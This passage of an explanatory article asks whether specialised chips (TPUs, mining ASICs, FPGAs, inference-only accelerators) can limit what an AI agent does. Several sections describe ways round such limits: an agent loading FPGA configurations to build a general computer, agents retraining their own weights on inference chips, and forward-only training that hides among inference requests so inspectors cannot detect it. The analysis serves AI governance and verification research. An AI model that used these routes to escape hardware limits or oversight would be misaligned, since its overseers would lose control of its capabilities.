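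The X5 performs 212,000 hashes per second on 1,350 watts, or 157 hashes per joule. Its successor, the X9, performs a million hashes per second on 2,472 watts, according to Bitmain (2025), or about 405 per joule. SChernykh's *RandomX v2 testing* collects measurements of ordinary CPUs from early 2026. A Ryzen 9 9950X desktop processor managed 95 hashes per joule at full power and 199 when held to 100 watts, and the most efficient laptop processor managed 318. These CPU figures leave out the rest of the computer, so the X9's real lead is somewhat larger than they suggest, at roughly one and a half to five times. The first Bitcoin ASICs, built with older transistors, beat CPUs by a factor of about 500.

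Evidence about the X9's design is weaker. Million Miner's *Bitmain Antminer X9 1 MH/s RandomX ASIC Miner for Monero*, a reseller's product page, says the X9 contains custom RISC-V cores. The page also claims that one X9 replaces 100 to 125 desktop CPUs, but this is too high because it assumes at most 10,000 hashes per second from a sixteen-core Ryzen 9 7950X. A tester in SChernykh's discussion got nearly 18,000 from a twelve-core chip of the same generation.

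Even a small lead worried Monero's supporters. CoinPro's *Monero Under Pressure* reports that the developers released a second version of RandomX on 25 March 2026. Among other changes, the new version lengthens each program from 256 to 384 instructions. In SChernykh's tests, the 9950X did about 50% more work per joule at full power than before. Hugo Quinteiro, a commentator whom CoinPro quotes, thinks the new version removes some of the miners' unintended advantages but expects Bitmain to respond with new optimisations.

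RandomX suggests that the more varied a job is, the less specialised a good chip for it can be. An agent's tools vary widely, since fixing a bug may involve running any program. A chip that ran all of them efficiently would look much like a CPU. The agent's model is far more regular, and Google designed its TPUs for that part.

### How the first TPU worked

Google considered special chips for its data centres as early as 2006, but the few suitable jobs could run almost for free on its spare capacity. *In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit* (Jouppi, Young and colleagues, 2017) reports that this changed in 2013, when Google projected that its data centres would have to double in size if people used voice search for three minutes a day. A team then designed, built and deployed the first TPU in 15 months.

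The main part of the chip is a grid of 256 by 256 small circuits, 65,536 in all, each of which can multiply two numbers and add the result to a running total. Engineers call this a systolic array, by analogy with the heartbeat, because data moves through it in regular pulses. Suppose the chip has to multiply a list of 256 inputs by a matrix of weights:

1. The chip loads one weight into each cell of the grid, where it stays for the whole operation.
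2. The inputs enter from the left, one for each row, and move one cell to the right on every clock cycle.
3. Each cell multiplies the passing input by its own weight, adds the product to the total arriving from the cell above, and passes the new total down.
4. A finished sum drops out of the bottom of each column, and the chip stores it.

More lists of inputs follow right behind the first. Once the grid is full, it does 65,536 multiplications and as many additions per cycle. At 700 million cycles per second, it peaks at 92 trillion operations per second.

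The host sent the TPU its instructions over a connection inside the server; the TPU did not fetch them itself. There were only about a dozen types of instruction, such as reading weights, multiplying matrices, applying a simple function to the results, and copying data to or from the host. None was a branch, so the chip could repeat an operation a set number of times but could not jump to a different instruction depending on a result.

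The first TPU could still do logic. One of the functions it could apply, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero. If *a* and *b* are bits, then ReLU(*a* + *b* − 1) equals 1 only when both are 1, which is the operation AND, and 1 − *a* gives NOT. A programmer could therefore lay out any fixed logic circuit that fitted in the chip's memory as a sequence of matrix multiplications, though this would be a very inefficient use of its 65,536 multipliers. The chip depended on the host to send results back in for repeated steps and to determine what ran next.

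### Why specialisation saves energy

Arithmetic accounts for only a small part of a general processor's energy use. Much of the rest goes to moving data and handling instructions.

The systolic array saves energy by moving less data. Jouppi and colleagues explain that reading a large on-chip memory takes much more energy than multiplying two numbers, and that the array reads each input once and uses it 256 times. The totals also pass from cell to cell without going through memory.

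A CPU uses a lot of chip area and energy to decide what to do because it has to handle programs that nobody can predict. RandomX's designers note that modern CPUs devote a lot of both to branches alone. The processor guesses which way a branch will go, starts on the work, and keeps enough information to undo it if the guess was wrong. In the first TPU, control circuits took up 2% of the chip. A single 12-byte instruction could start a multiplication for a batch of 200 inputs, or about 13 million multiply-and-add steps.

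The TPU also worked with 8-bit integers, which are less precise than 16-bit floating-point numbers but take only about a sixth as much energy to multiply and about a thirteenth as much to add.

A mining chip saves energy in the same ways, but more completely, because it has no instructions and hardly any memory. Xie, Davidson and colleagues (2018) say that specialised data centres improve energy efficiency and cost by orders of magnitude, in *Extreme Datacenter Specialization for Planet-Scale Computing*. These gains depend on the chip having enough suitable work to do. Designing an ASIC is expensive (the masks for one early Bitcoin chip cost about $500,000), and Taylor argues that it makes sense when running a computation on ordinary hardware becomes very expensive.

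Jouppi and colleagues compared the TPU with an Intel server CPU and an Nvidia K80 GPU from the same period, using six neural networks that represented 95% of Google's inference demand. On average, the TPU was about 15 to 30 times faster and delivered about 30 to 80 times the performance per watt. Four of the six networks spent much of their time waiting for weights to arrive from memory, and the team estimated that a TPU with the GPU's faster memory would have been 30 to 50 times faster than the other chips. The GPU did poorly because Google's services needed quick answers, which prevented it from processing many requests together. The comparison is fair for Google's work in 2015 but is weak evidence of how TPUs and GPUs compare today.

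### How TPUs broadened

The first TPU ran only inference because Google was in a hurry and could buy GPUs for training. Developers trained nearly all networks with floating-point numbers, since training depends on adding up very small corrections. 8-bit integers were usually good enough for running the finished network. The chip also treated weights as read-only.

The second generation, in 2017, was designed for training. Google added floating-point arithmetic, much faster memory, and direct links that let many chips work on one model. Each core also had a small general-purpose control unit that fetched its own instructions and could handle loops and addresses, so the TPU could now do some of the work that the first design had left to the host.

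These changes made the chips useful outside AI, at least for problems that are mostly arithmetic on large grids of numbers. Researchers at Alphabet, Google's parent company, used 2,048 cores of third-generation TPUs to multiply two matrices, each with more than a million rows and columns, in about two minutes. Others have used TPUs to simulate magnetic materials. A word processor is a poor fit because it runs in small, irregular steps and a TPU has no screen, keyboard or file system of its own. Google Cloud says TPUs can't run one, but the later chips are probably limited by speed and access to things like a screen and keyboard, rather than by the kinds of computation they can do.

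Google has since begun to specialise again. SiliconANGLE's *Two new TPUs to power the next wave of AI training* (2026) reports that Google launched its eighth generation on 22 April 2026 with one chip for training, the TPU 8t, and another for inference, the TPU 8i. According to Vahdat's *Our eighth generation TPUs*, the 8t has more computing power, and up to 9,600 chips can work together with two petabytes of shared memory. The 8i has more memory bandwidth, for producing tokens quickly, and 384 megabytes of on-chip memory to hold the data a model is actively using.

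The division between training and inference chips is not strict. Vahdat, Google's chief technologist for AI infrastructure, writes that "both chips can run various workloads" and presents the split as a matter of efficiency. Labelling a chip for inference does not by itself determine how well it can train models. Google also doubled the number of CPU hosts per server for the 8i, the chip it markets for running agents, which put more general-purpose computing around the more specialised accelerator.

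Designers of Bitcoin mining chips had no similar reason to make them more flexible. A chip with spare flexibility would use more energy per hash and be less profitable than one without it. Google's designers were planning for networks that nobody had invented yet, and wrote that they wanted the first TPU to suit the needs of "2015 and beyond".

### When slow means unable

Suppose an agent must produce a million tokens to complete a task, and suitable hardware generates 100 tokens per second. These illustrative numbers show how much the size of the overhead matters.

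| Overhead | Time for the task |
|---|---|
| None | 2.8 hours |
| 100 times | 11.6 days |
| 10,000 times | 3.2 years |

By Jouppi and colleagues' measurements, moving from a TPU to a CPU of the same period would make the work 15 to 30 times slower, turning 2.8 hours into about two to three and a half days. For many purposes, that would only be a nuisance. If the agent ran 100 times slower, it could still write a book or search for a mathematical proof, but it could not answer a customer or defend a network during an attack. At 10,000 times slower, few tasks would still be worth finishing, and if energy use rose by the same factor, a task that needed $1 of electricity would need $10,000.

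A computer that can do a calculation in principle is still incapable of it in practice if the answer arrives too late to be useful or costs more than it is worth. *Bitcoin mining on an Apollo Guidance Computer* (2019) describes an extreme case, a working mining program for the computer that guided the Apollo missions to the Moon. The program takes 10.3 seconds per hash, so mining a block would take about a million times the age of the universe.

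Adding more chips helps if the work can be divided. Bitcoin mining divides perfectly because each nonce is a separate attempt, although the 64 rounds within one hash must happen in order. An agent's work divides only partly, because each token depends on the tokens before it, so a hundred slow chips can't each write a hundredth of one answer at the same time. They can each hold part of the weights and share the arithmetic for each token, which speeds up the work until the time spent passing results between chips cancels out the gain. If the task has separate parts, the chips can also run a hundred copies of the agent to work on them.

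An agent can afford to work slowly when the problem stays the same in the meantime. A proof is as useful in three years as it is today, but a bug fix may be worthless after a week. Hardware also improves while the agent waits. The Antminer S23 does about ten times as much work per joule as the S9 did, and a gain of that size would cut the 3.2-year task to about four months at the same power. A speed limit that looks safe at first can therefore weaken over time, even if nobody tampers with the chip.

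## What changes when the circuit itself can be rewritten?

A Bitcoin mining chip's circuit is fixed at the factory, but an FPGA's owner sets its circuit by loading a configuration file. The FPGA works as that circuit until somebody loads a different file. When ASICs made FPGA mining unprofitable, miners could still load other circuits onto their FPGA boards.

### How an FPGA works

An FPGA contains thousands of tiny memories called lookup tables. A common type has six inputs and one output, and it stores 64 bits, one for each possible combination of inputs. The table reads its inputs as a number from 0 to 63 and outputs the bit at that position.

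Whoever fills in the 64 bits therefore chooses the function. AMD's *Primitive*, a reference page from a major FPGA maker, gives the values for two familiar ones:

- For AND, position 63 holds a 1 and every other position holds a 0. The output is 1 only when all six inputs are 1.
- For OR, position 0 holds a 0 and every other position holds a 1. The output is 0 only when all six inputs are 0.

The same table can check whether six bits contain an odd number of 1s. The designer stores a 1 at each of the 32 positions whose binary form has an odd number of 1s, and a 0 at the other 32. The table can store any rule that turns six bits into a single bit, and there are 2<sup>64</sup> such rules, one for each way of filling the table.

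Bigger functions need several tables, so the chip has a network of wires and programmable switches to connect them. According to AMD's *CLB Overview* (2025), each logic block connects to this network through its own switch matrix. Flip-flops next to the tables each hold one bit from one clock cycle to the next. Most FPGAs also have larger blocks of memory and ready-made multipliers. The configuration file, or bitstream, sets the contents of the tables and the positions of the switches. Many FPGAs lose these settings when the power goes off and reload them from a flash memory chip when power returns.

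An FPGA thus has everything a general computer needs. Its flip-flops and memory blocks are rewritable, its tables can implement choices that depend on data, and its wires can carry an output back to an input. Some tables can also change during operation. AMD's *CFGLUT5* describes a five-input table with extra inputs for new contents, so one part of a running circuit can rewrite the logic of another.

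### An LED controller that became a computer

A processor is also a circuit, so a large enough FPGA can implement one. Engineers call this a soft processor. A simple 8-bit one needs fewer than 200 lookup tables, and a fairly fast 32-bit one needs about 2,000.

The Colorlight 5A-75B, a card that costs about $15, receives picture data over a network cable and sends control signals to the panels of a large LED display. Chubby75, a project that reverse-engineers such cards, identified the card's main chip as a Lattice FPGA, for which open-source tools can produce configuration files. Hackaday's *New Part Day* noted that the FPGA is big enough for a RISC-V processor and that the card also has memory chips and two fast network ports.

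Hobbyists soon put such cards to other uses. In *ColorCNC Colorlight 5A-75E/5A-75B as FPGA controller board*, the forum user romanetz described turning one into a machine-tool controller, with spare capacity for a 32-bit processor running at 50 MHz with 4 megabytes of memory. The magazine Paged Out! described a working soft processor, built on an older LED card, that ran C programs. Such a card can in principle run any program that fits in its memory.

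The hobbyists did not have to alter the FPGA itself, but they did have to solder pins onto the card to load a new configuration. HUB75HAT's *Preparing your 5A-75B* explains that the card comes without these pins. An AI agent would need a person to do the soldering, or some other way to load the configuration.

Size is harder to overcome. At one byte per weight, 4 megabytes can hold a model with about four million weights, while a 70-billion-weight model needs 17,500 times as much memory. Large processors are also difficult to fit on an FPGA. *Quantifying the Gap Between FPGA and Custom CMOS to Aid Microarchitectural Design* (Wong, Betz and Rose, 2014) describes an attempt to implement one core of Intel's Nehalem, a PC processor. The core needed about three times the capacity of the largest FPGA in its family. Engineers split it across five FPGAs, where it ran at 520 kilohertz, thousands of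 times slower than the real chip.

### What flexibility costs

Kuon and Rose (2007) made the classic measurement in *Measuring the Gap Between FPGAs and ASICs*. They implemented the same circuits on an FPGA and as ASICs, using 90-nanometre processes for both. Circuits that used only lookup tables and flip-flops took up 35 times as much area on the FPGA, on average. In a similar FPGA that they modelled, the tables and flip-flops filled only 3.4% of the area, and the circuitry that makes the connections programmable filled most of the rest. Multipliers and memory blocks built into the FPGA as fixed circuits narrow the gap. Circuits that used both took up 18 times as much area as the ASIC versions.

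More recently, Boutros, Yazdanshenas and Betz compared designs that run image-recognition networks on both kinds of chip (*You Cannot Improve What You Do not Measure*, 2018). Darvishi compared a simple processor on both (*Pipeline-Stage-Resolved Timing Characterization*, 2025) and found that on the FPGA, signals on the slowest path spent about 68% of their time in the wires and switches between tables.

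The table shows how many times more area, time or power the FPGA needed.

| Comparison | Area | Time | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kuon and Rose: tables and flip-flops only | 35 | 3.4–4.6 | 14 |
| Wong and colleagues: complete commercial processors | 17–27 | 18–26 | – |
| Boutros and colleagues: image-recognition networks | 8.7 | 2.8–6.3 | – |
| Darvishi: simple RISC-V processor | – | 3.7 | – |

Commercial processors lose the most speed because their makers optimise the original circuits by hand. Darvishi's figure probably overstates the penalty for flexibility, since the ASIC used a 7-nanometre process and the FPGA an older 20-nanometre one.

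*Evaluating Computing Platforms for Sustainability* (2026) uses lower estimates from an earlier study. For neural networks, an FPGA with the same performance as an ASIC needs 4 times the area and 3 times the power. For cryptography, the earlier study found no gap. That is hard to reconcile with Bitcoin mining, where an early ASIC used about a sixth as much energy per hash as an FPGA board.

A slowdown of 3 to 26 times would turn a 2.8-hour job into one that takes between about eight hours and three days, provided the FPGA has enough memory and can read it quickly enough.

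Changing the circuit also takes time. Itoh and Kadomoto (2026), in *LLM Agent-Based Design of RISC-V CPUs with FPGA-in-the-Loop Evaluation*, timed this for a processor on a mid-sized FPGA. Compiling the design into a configuration file, loading it and running an 11-second benchmark took 24.5 minutes. When the file was already compiled, loading it and running the benchmark took 27.5 seconds. An FPGA's owner can therefore switch between prepared circuits in well under a minute, whereas a new cutting-edge ASIC takes years to develop.

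### Can AI agents design the circuits?

An agent that wanted a general computer on an FPGA could use one of the free soft processor designs available online instead of designing its own. Design skill matters more for circuits that nobody has published, such as an accelerator suited to the agent's own model.

Designing hardware means writing code in a special language, testing it in a simulator, and fixing what fails. Allam, Mansour and Shalan (2025), in *ASIC-Agent*, point out that a language model alone cannot run or debug code. They gave models a sandbox with chip-design tools, and with Claude 4 Sonnet the system automated a broad range of design tasks. Mohammed (2025), in *Architect in the Loop Agentic Hardware Design and Verification*, reports that agents designed and tested a 32-bit processor similar to RISC-V with an engineer's guidance, especially in debugging.

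By March 2026, an agent could do this without guidance. In *Design Conductor*, Krishna, Krishna and Chin (2026) describe a system made by their company, Verkor, that turned a 219-word list of requirements into a complete processor layout in 12 hours. The agent had a command line, manuals and Spike, a program that simulates a correct RISC-V processor. It ran test programs on its own design and compared every result with Spike's. In one case, it noticed a wrong value, traced it to instructions that the processor should have discarded after a jump, and worked out what to fix. The layout reached 1.48 gigahertz, short of the 1.6 requested. It follows a design kit made for research, so it is not ready to manufacture.

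Itoh and Kadomoto tested their agents' work on a real FPGA. A person set goals, suggested directions and approved the work, while agents based on Claude, GPT and Qwen models wrote and tested the circuits. They started with a basic processor and made it about 21 times faster on a standard benchmark. The final processor was 12% faster per clock cycle than the best published open-source soft processor in the researchers' comparison, but it used more than twice as many lookup tables. Its benchmark score was still less than a quarter of the score for Verkor's layout, which Krishna and colleagues compare to a low-end Intel processor from 2011.

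Access to the board also improved the agents' decisions. One modified design looked faster in a short simulation but was 10% slower over the full benchmark because it got stuck in a slow state after 237 repetitions. The agents rejected it after two runs on the board, more than three hours before the full simulation confirmed the problem.

*LACE* (2026), however, reviews earlier systems and concludes that none can yet generate whole processors "with high success rates". One reason it gives is that the code for a single open-source processor can exceed 243,000 tokens, more than some models can read at once. The two processors above show that agents can now manage such projects, but two successes are too few to establish how often agents would succeed. In the logged part of Itoh and Kadomoto's project, the agents produced 29 candidate designs to get three improvements.

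A working circuit can still waste hardware. *GRADE-RTL* (2026) compared correct AI-written circuits with reference designs on an FPGA. Simple control and communication circuits came close to the references, but some models' versions of a multiplier used far more flip-flops. On an FPGA with little room to spare, this waste could keep a design from fitting.

### Who can load a new circuit?

An FPGA's owner can restrict who rewrites it. Many modern FPGAs can check for a digital signature on each configuration file and reject any file that wasn't signed with the owner's key. The owner sets this up by burning fuses inside the chip, and nobody can reset them. On some chips, the owner can also permanently disable the port that engineers use for loading and debugging.

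Cloud companies that rent out FPGAs have to let customers load their own circuits, so they check the circuits first. Amazon's customers submit a compiled design, and Amazon checks it and generates the configuration file. Amazon also reserves part of the chip for its own circuit, which handles the connection to the host. The checks reject some designs that could interfere with the hardware, such as those with certain feedback loops that rapidly switch on and off. But the checks are not meant to keep customers from building a processor, which is a normal use of an FPGA.

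A circuit's design doesn't always reveal what the circuit will do. Thompson (1996), in *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics*, used a program that imitates evolution to configure an FPGA to tell a 1-kilohertz signal from a 10-kilohertz one. The program loaded each candidate configuration onto a real chip, measured how well it performed, and bred new candidates from the best ones. After thousands of generations, it found a circuit that could do the task without a clock, as Elektor's *Circuit Shorts* (2021) recounts. Some of the circuit's cells had no wired path to the cells that did the work, but the circuit performed worse without them.

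Someone who checked only the logic diagram would have dismissed those cells as unused. The circuit worked in a way nobody had planned, but it did only the job Thompson had selected it for. So the experiment is better evidence that inspection can miss physical effects than that FPGAs take on new tasks by themselves.

How much an FPGA limits an agent depends on the agent's permissions. If an agent can only send pictures to a $15 FPGA-based LED controller card, the card can only display them. If the agent can also load a configuration file, it can turn the same card into a small general-purpose computer, limited mainly by 4 megabytes of memory and a slow clock. An agent that cannot change the configuration gets the same computer if the owner has already installed a soft processor and lets the agent supply programs for it.

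## Can a chip built only to run AI models also train them?

An agent that could train its own model might gain abilities it did not start with. Several companies build chips for inference alone, but running an agent on one probably wouldn't prevent its weights from being changed. Training uses mostly the same arithmetic as inference, and programmers have already trained networks on a chip that has no operation for training. For the largest models, a shortage of memory or of fast links between chips is a more serious obstacle.

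### What training adds

Inference runs data through a model's layers in order, from the first to the last. This is a forward pass. The usual training method, backpropagation, needs more steps:

1. The chip runs a forward pass and keeps the inputs to every layer.
2. It compares the model's output with the right answer and calculates the loss, a number that measures how wrong the output is.
3. In the backward pass, it works from the last layer to the first and calculates the gradient, which states how much the loss would change if each weight rose slightly.
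4. An optimiser moves each weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss.

A single layer shows what kind of arithmetic the backward pass needs. Suppose the layer multiplies a matrix of inputs X by a matrix of weights W to get its output, Y = XW. Let G be the gradient of the loss with respect to Y, which arrives from the layer after it. Then:

gradient for the weights = XᵀG

gradient for the inputs = GWᵀ

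The raised T means the matrix's rows and columns are swapped. The weight gradient goes to the optimiser, and the input gradient goes to the previous layer, which uses it as its own G.

For example, if the input is (1, 2) and the weights are 3 and 0 in the first row and 1 and 2 in the second, the output is (5, 4). If the right answer is (4, 6), the output is 1 too high and 2 too low. With half the squared error as the loss, G is (1, −2). Multiplying Xᵀ by G gives 1 and −2 in the first row and 2 and −4 in the second. Subtracting a tenth of these numbers from the weights leaves 2.9 and 0.2 in the first row and 0.8 and 2.4 in the second. The layer's output is now (4.5, 5), so one update has halved both errors.

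The forward pass needs one matrix multiplication for this layer, and the backward pass needs two more of the same size. Training therefore takes about three times as much arithmetic as inference on the same data, but it is the same kind of arithmetic. The gradients of the functions between the layers are no harder to compute. The gradient of ReLU, for instance, is 1 where the input was positive and 0 elsewhere.

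Memory is a bigger difference. During training, the chip has to hold the gradients and the inputs to every layer until the backward pass reaches that layer. Adam, the most common optimiser, also keeps two running averages for each weight. For OPT-30B, a model with 30 billion weights, *Probe-Space Preconditioning for Fast and Stable Zero-Order Training* (2026) puts the total at about 600 gigabytes, compared with about 60 for forward passes alone. Large training runs also split the data among many chips, which must combine their gradients before each update, so the chips need fast links.

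None of this requires a special training circuit, but a chip can still lack something that training normally needs. The first TPU, for example, had no floating-point arithmetic and treated its weights as read-only.

### Training on Apple's Neural Engine

Apple has built a matrix accelerator called the Neural Engine into its phone chips since 2017 and its Mac chips since 2020. Apps normally use it through Core ML, Apple's library for running models, which decides whether each part of a model runs on the CPU, the GPU or the Neural Engine. Core ML can fine-tune a model (train an existing model a little further) on the device, but it runs the backward pass on the GPU or CPU.

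In *Apple Neural Engine*, Bryngelson (2026) reverse-engineered the chip and its software and found a way for an ordinary program to send work to the engine directly. Apple does not document or support this route, and operating system updates break it. Bryngelson then searched Apple's compiler for operations that compute gradients, found them only for the GPU, and concluded that "at the operation level the engine is inference-only."

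The engine could train a network anyway. Software on the host expressed both the backward pass and the optimiser as series of forward operations, such as multiplications and additions. Most gradients were easy to express this way. The weight gradient of a convolution, a layer that slides a small filter across an image, was harder because the engine has no suitable operation. The software cut the image into patches and used an ordinary matrix multiplication, so the step needs more computing resources as the number of images grows.

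The weights also had to be changeable, but compilers for the engine normally build them into the program as constants. Bryngelson instead supplied them as inputs and used the same block of memory for each step's output and the next step's input. The weights and Adam's running averages then stayed in place, and the host sent only new images, their labels and the size of the next update.

The test trained a small network to recognise handwritten digits. On an M1 chip, its accuracy on new images rose from 8.5%, about the same as guessing, to 87.9% after 50 steps and 90.8% after 300. On an M5 it reached 90.7%. Training was no faster on the engine than on the CPU or GPU. Each step involved little computation, and most of the time went on sending requests to the engine and waiting for its response.

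Low precision also caused overflow. The engine uses 16-bit floating-point numbers, which cannot exceed 65,504, and on M1 and M2 chips one operation internally multiplies its values by 16. Any input to that operation above 4,094 therefore becomes infinite and ruins the gradient. Training software often multiplies the loss by a large factor to keep tiny gradients from rounding to zero, which makes overflow more likely. In one of Bryngelson's tests, a factor of 384 worked but 512 produced an infinity. A check before training can catch this, and newer chips handle the operation differently.

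A digit recogniser is very different from a language model, but *Orion* (Kumaresan, 2026) reports training a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on a laptop-class M4 Max chip. The model had 110 million weights and was trained on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. A thousand training steps took 22 minutes.

The engine did less of the computation than in Bryngelson's experiment. It ran the forward pass and computed GWᵀ, while the CPU computed XᵀG, the loss and the optimiser's updates. The CPU also handled the last layer, whose 32,000 outputs were too many for the engine.

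Kumaresan's software built the weights into compiled programs. An early version recompiled the programs after every update, which took 4.2 seconds and accounted for 84% of the running time. A later version swapped the weight files on disk and reloaded them, which took 0.49 seconds, still more than a third of the average step. Bryngelson avoided the reloading by supplying the weights as inputs. The delay therefore came from the way Kumaresan's software prepared its programs rather than from the chip.

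Both projects are small, and neither gives a reason to train on the engine instead of the GPU on the same chip. But they are good evidence that a chip can lack a "train" operation and still be able to train models.

### What the engine cannot do

The Neural Engine is limited in the kinds of computation it can run. It executes each compiled program as a fixed sequence of operations and cannot choose a different path based on a value it has just computed. Training hardly needs this kind of branching.

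Programmers can often avoid branching. For example, the engine can compute both branches of an "if" and use a mask of 0s and 1s to keep the right result. A loop with a known number of repetitions can be written out as a longer chain of operations, as it was in early eBPF programs. Bryngelson used this method to factorise matrices, but only up to about 32 rows and columns, because the chains got too long to compile quickly.

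A single program still can't run a loop whose length depends on the data, such as "repeat until the error is below 0.001". The programmer has to choose a fixed number of repetitions that should cover the worst case. The program also can't produce an output whose size depends on the data. A program meant to select the values above some threshold has to return every value, along with a mask that marks the ones to keep.

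A training step has the same shape every time, so it fits these rules. Only the host can stop training because the model no longer improves, or stop text generation because the model has produced its end marker. An engine without a host could do neither, but it also could not start a program.

### Training with forward passes alone

Backpropagation is the standard way to train a neural network because it is efficient, but other methods never run a backward pass. Zeroth-order methods need only the loss, which any inference chip can help to calculate:

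1. Choose a small random change to all the weights.
2. Run the model with the change added, and again with it subtracted.
3. Compare the two losses, and move the weights towards the better side by an amount that depends on the difference.
4. Repeat with a new random change.

The software does not need to store the inputs to each layer, any gradients or Adam's averages. It does not need to store the random change either, because it can generate the same numbers again from the same seed. OPT-30B therefore needs only 60 gigabytes of memory.

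The drawback is that each pair of runs measures a single number, however many weights the model has. Suppose the random change raises all four weights of the layer in the earlier example equally. The loss falls, so the method raises all four, although backpropagation would have lowered two of them. Over many random changes, the average movement approaches the true gradient, but with billions of weights this can take a very large number of runs.

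Recent work has reduced the computation needed to train models using only forward passes. *AdaMeZO* (2026) reports up to 70% fewer forward passes than MeZO, an earlier method for fine-tuning language models. *Probe-Space Preconditioning for Fast and Stable Zero-Order Training* gets better results by testing many random changes before each update and making fewer updates. It also notes that these methods have generally lagged behind backpropagation. A small organisation can afford these runs, at least for modest models. In *GRZO* (2026), fine-tuning a model with 8 or 13 billion weights for one task took about four to eight hours on a server with eight GPUs.

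Software written for inference can do this kind of training with almost no changes. Li and Ding (2026), in *Inference-Native Zeroth-Order Optimization for LLMs*, ran the forward passes through an ordinary inference engine, the program that serves a model to its users. On a model with 14 billion weights, a training step took only 1.16% longer than the same amount of inference. The main weights stayed frozen, and the training runs shared batches on the GPU with ordinary requests. Someone who measured only how busy the chips were would have trouble telling that some requests were training the model.

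Evolution strategies are a related method that tests a whole population of slightly different models before each update. *Beyond the Best Guess* (2026) gives the rule, which in words is:

new weights = old weights + step size × average of (score × random change)

The weights move towards changes that scored well relative to the rest of the population and away from changes that scored badly. The score can be anything a program can calculate, such as whether the model solved a mathematics problem.

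Researchers long assumed that evolution strategies could not work for large models. In *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) used them to fine-tune every weight in models with billions of weights. The method was slow because each member of the population, a randomly changed copy of the model, needs its own set of weights, and moving so many weights through memory takes a long time. In *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale*, Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues (2025) solved most of this problem by building each random change from two thin matrices, so that all members share the main weights and each adds only a small correction. Training ran at up to 91% of the speed of pure inference and, for large populations, about a hundred times faster than the simple version. On reasoning tasks, the results were competitive with GRPO, a standard reinforcement learning method that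 uses backpropagation.

Sarkar and colleagues also trained a language model from scratch using only integers, with populations of up to 1,048,576. It needed 3.40 bits to predict each byte of new text, compared with 3.58 for a conventional transformer trained with a basic form of backpropagation (lower is better). This result weakens the idea that a chip limited to 8-bit integers, like the first TPU, could never train anything. It does not show that evolution strategies are the better method, since the two networks had different designs and modern large models need less than 1 bit. Sarkar and colleagues found that training from scratch needed very large populations, and they consider methods that test one change at a time unsuitable for it.

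### How much of reinforcement learning is inference?

Developers use reinforcement learning to make models better at tasks such as programming and mathematics, and an agent might use it to improve itself. The model makes many attempts at a problem, a program or another model scores them, and an update makes the successful attempts more likely. The attempts are plain inference, and only the update needs a backward pass.

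Generating a token takes roughly two operations per weight, one multiplication and one addition. Training on that token takes about six, because the update repeats the forward pass and adds a backward pass that takes twice as many operations. If the developer trains on every attempt, generation is about a quarter of the arithmetic. If the developer keeps only one attempt in four, generation takes eight operations for every six spent on training, or about 57% of the total.

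Generation probably takes a larger share of the training time than of the arithmetic, because decoding rereads the weights for every token, while the update can process all the tokens of a finished attempt together. Agents also spend time waiting for their tools. With evolution strategies, nearly all of the work is inference, and the rest is a weighted sum.

A developer could therefore generate a model's attempts at tasks on many inference chips and update its weights on fewer chips suited to training. Limiting the inference chips to running models would not prevent this, but restricting access to the training chips would.

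### An inference chip that runs Doom

The latest inference chips are more flexible than the Neural Engine. In June, OpenAI (2026) announced its first chip, Jalapeño, which it described as a new design for running large language models. In August, OpenAI reported in *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026) that the chip did 1.5 to 1.9 times as much work per watt on three openly available models as the Nvidia systems it was compared with. OpenAI plans to start using the chip by the end of 2026.

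According to Axios' *OpenAI says its Jalapeño chip offers spicy performance* (2026), OpenAI did not design Jalapeño for training new models, so the company still depends heavily on Nvidia. TechInsights' *OpenAI Jalapeño* calls the chip "inference only". Both accurately describe the chip's intended use, but its hardware can do a good deal more.

In *OpenAI Jalapeño*, Shan, Xie and Nanos (2026) describe a visit to OpenAI's laboratory, where they saw the chip and watched some of the tests. The chip has a grid of multipliers like a TPU's, alongside general-purpose cores and cores for 32-bit arithmetic, which is precise enough for an optimiser. OpenAI's engineers showed them a fluid simulation and the 1993 video game *Doom* running on the chip at 36 frames per second. *Doom* has to respond to the player's actions, so Jalapeño can evidently run programs whose steps depend on data.

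Software may not be much of an obstacle either. A backward pass would require new low-level code for the chip, but so does every new type of model. OpenAI used its Codex agent to get the three open models running fast within two months, though none was in the original plan. Shan and colleagues report that Codex also ported *Doom* from prompts alone.

Jalapeño can therefore almost certainly run a backward pass. Its efficiency at this is unknown because OpenAI's August results cover only inference. Its multipliers work best with very low-precision numbers, which makes training more delicate. The chip could also contribute to reinforcement learning without running a backward pass, by generating the attempts the model is trained on. Each group of eight chips has a host with a 400-gigabit-per-second network connection, so updated weights for a 70-gigabyte model could arrive in about a second and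 a half.

### Could a chip maker block training?

Some researchers would like inference chips to be deliberately designed to be bad at training. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) consider how two countries that had agreed not to train very large models could check on each other. If a data centre contained only chips that were no good for training, inspectors could worry less about it. Scher and Thiergart name Groq's chips, Amazon's Inferentia and the transformer chip Sohu as existing designs that favour inference. They rate the feasibility of inference-only chips as medium and estimate that developing them would take one to four years.

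They also warn against relying on a chip's label, because people could probably repurpose some current inference chips for training without much effort. They cite a 2023 blog post that describes doing this with Inferentia. To reassure inspectors, a chip would have to be designed to be particularly inefficient at training. Scher and Thiergart think some existing chips might qualify, for instance because they carry out operations in an inflexible order. The Neural Engine is a discouraging precedent, since its order of operations is also fixed and a training step still fit into it. Scher and Thiergart expect that people would put substantial effort into overcoming such limits.

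Another option is to keep a flexible chip and forbid only backpropagation. Scher and Thiergart rate the feasibility of this as low, estimate that it would take two to fifteen years to develop, and say it "may be impossible". Backpropagation is mathematically similar to other operations, so they think a ban would probably require replacing all AI software with approved libraries and preventing developers from writing code outside them.

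A simpler rule that blocked the chip from multiplying two matrices it had just computed would prevent it from calculating XᵀG, but would also prevent it from running the transformers it was built for. In the single layer above, inference multiplies the inputs by stored weights, whereas XᵀG multiplies two freshly computed matrices. But a transformer's attention step, which compares each token with the others, also multiplies two freshly computed matrices during inference, and one of them has its rows and columns swapped, as X does in XᵀG.

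Scher and Thiergart mention other possible signs of training. Inference sends data through the layers in only one direction, so a data centre could arrange its chips to pass data only forwards. Inspectors could also watch for changes to the weights in memory, though it is unclear how reliable this would be. Forward-only training would satisfy the one-way rule. Li and Ding's method would also make weight changes harder to detect, because the main weights stay frozen during training.

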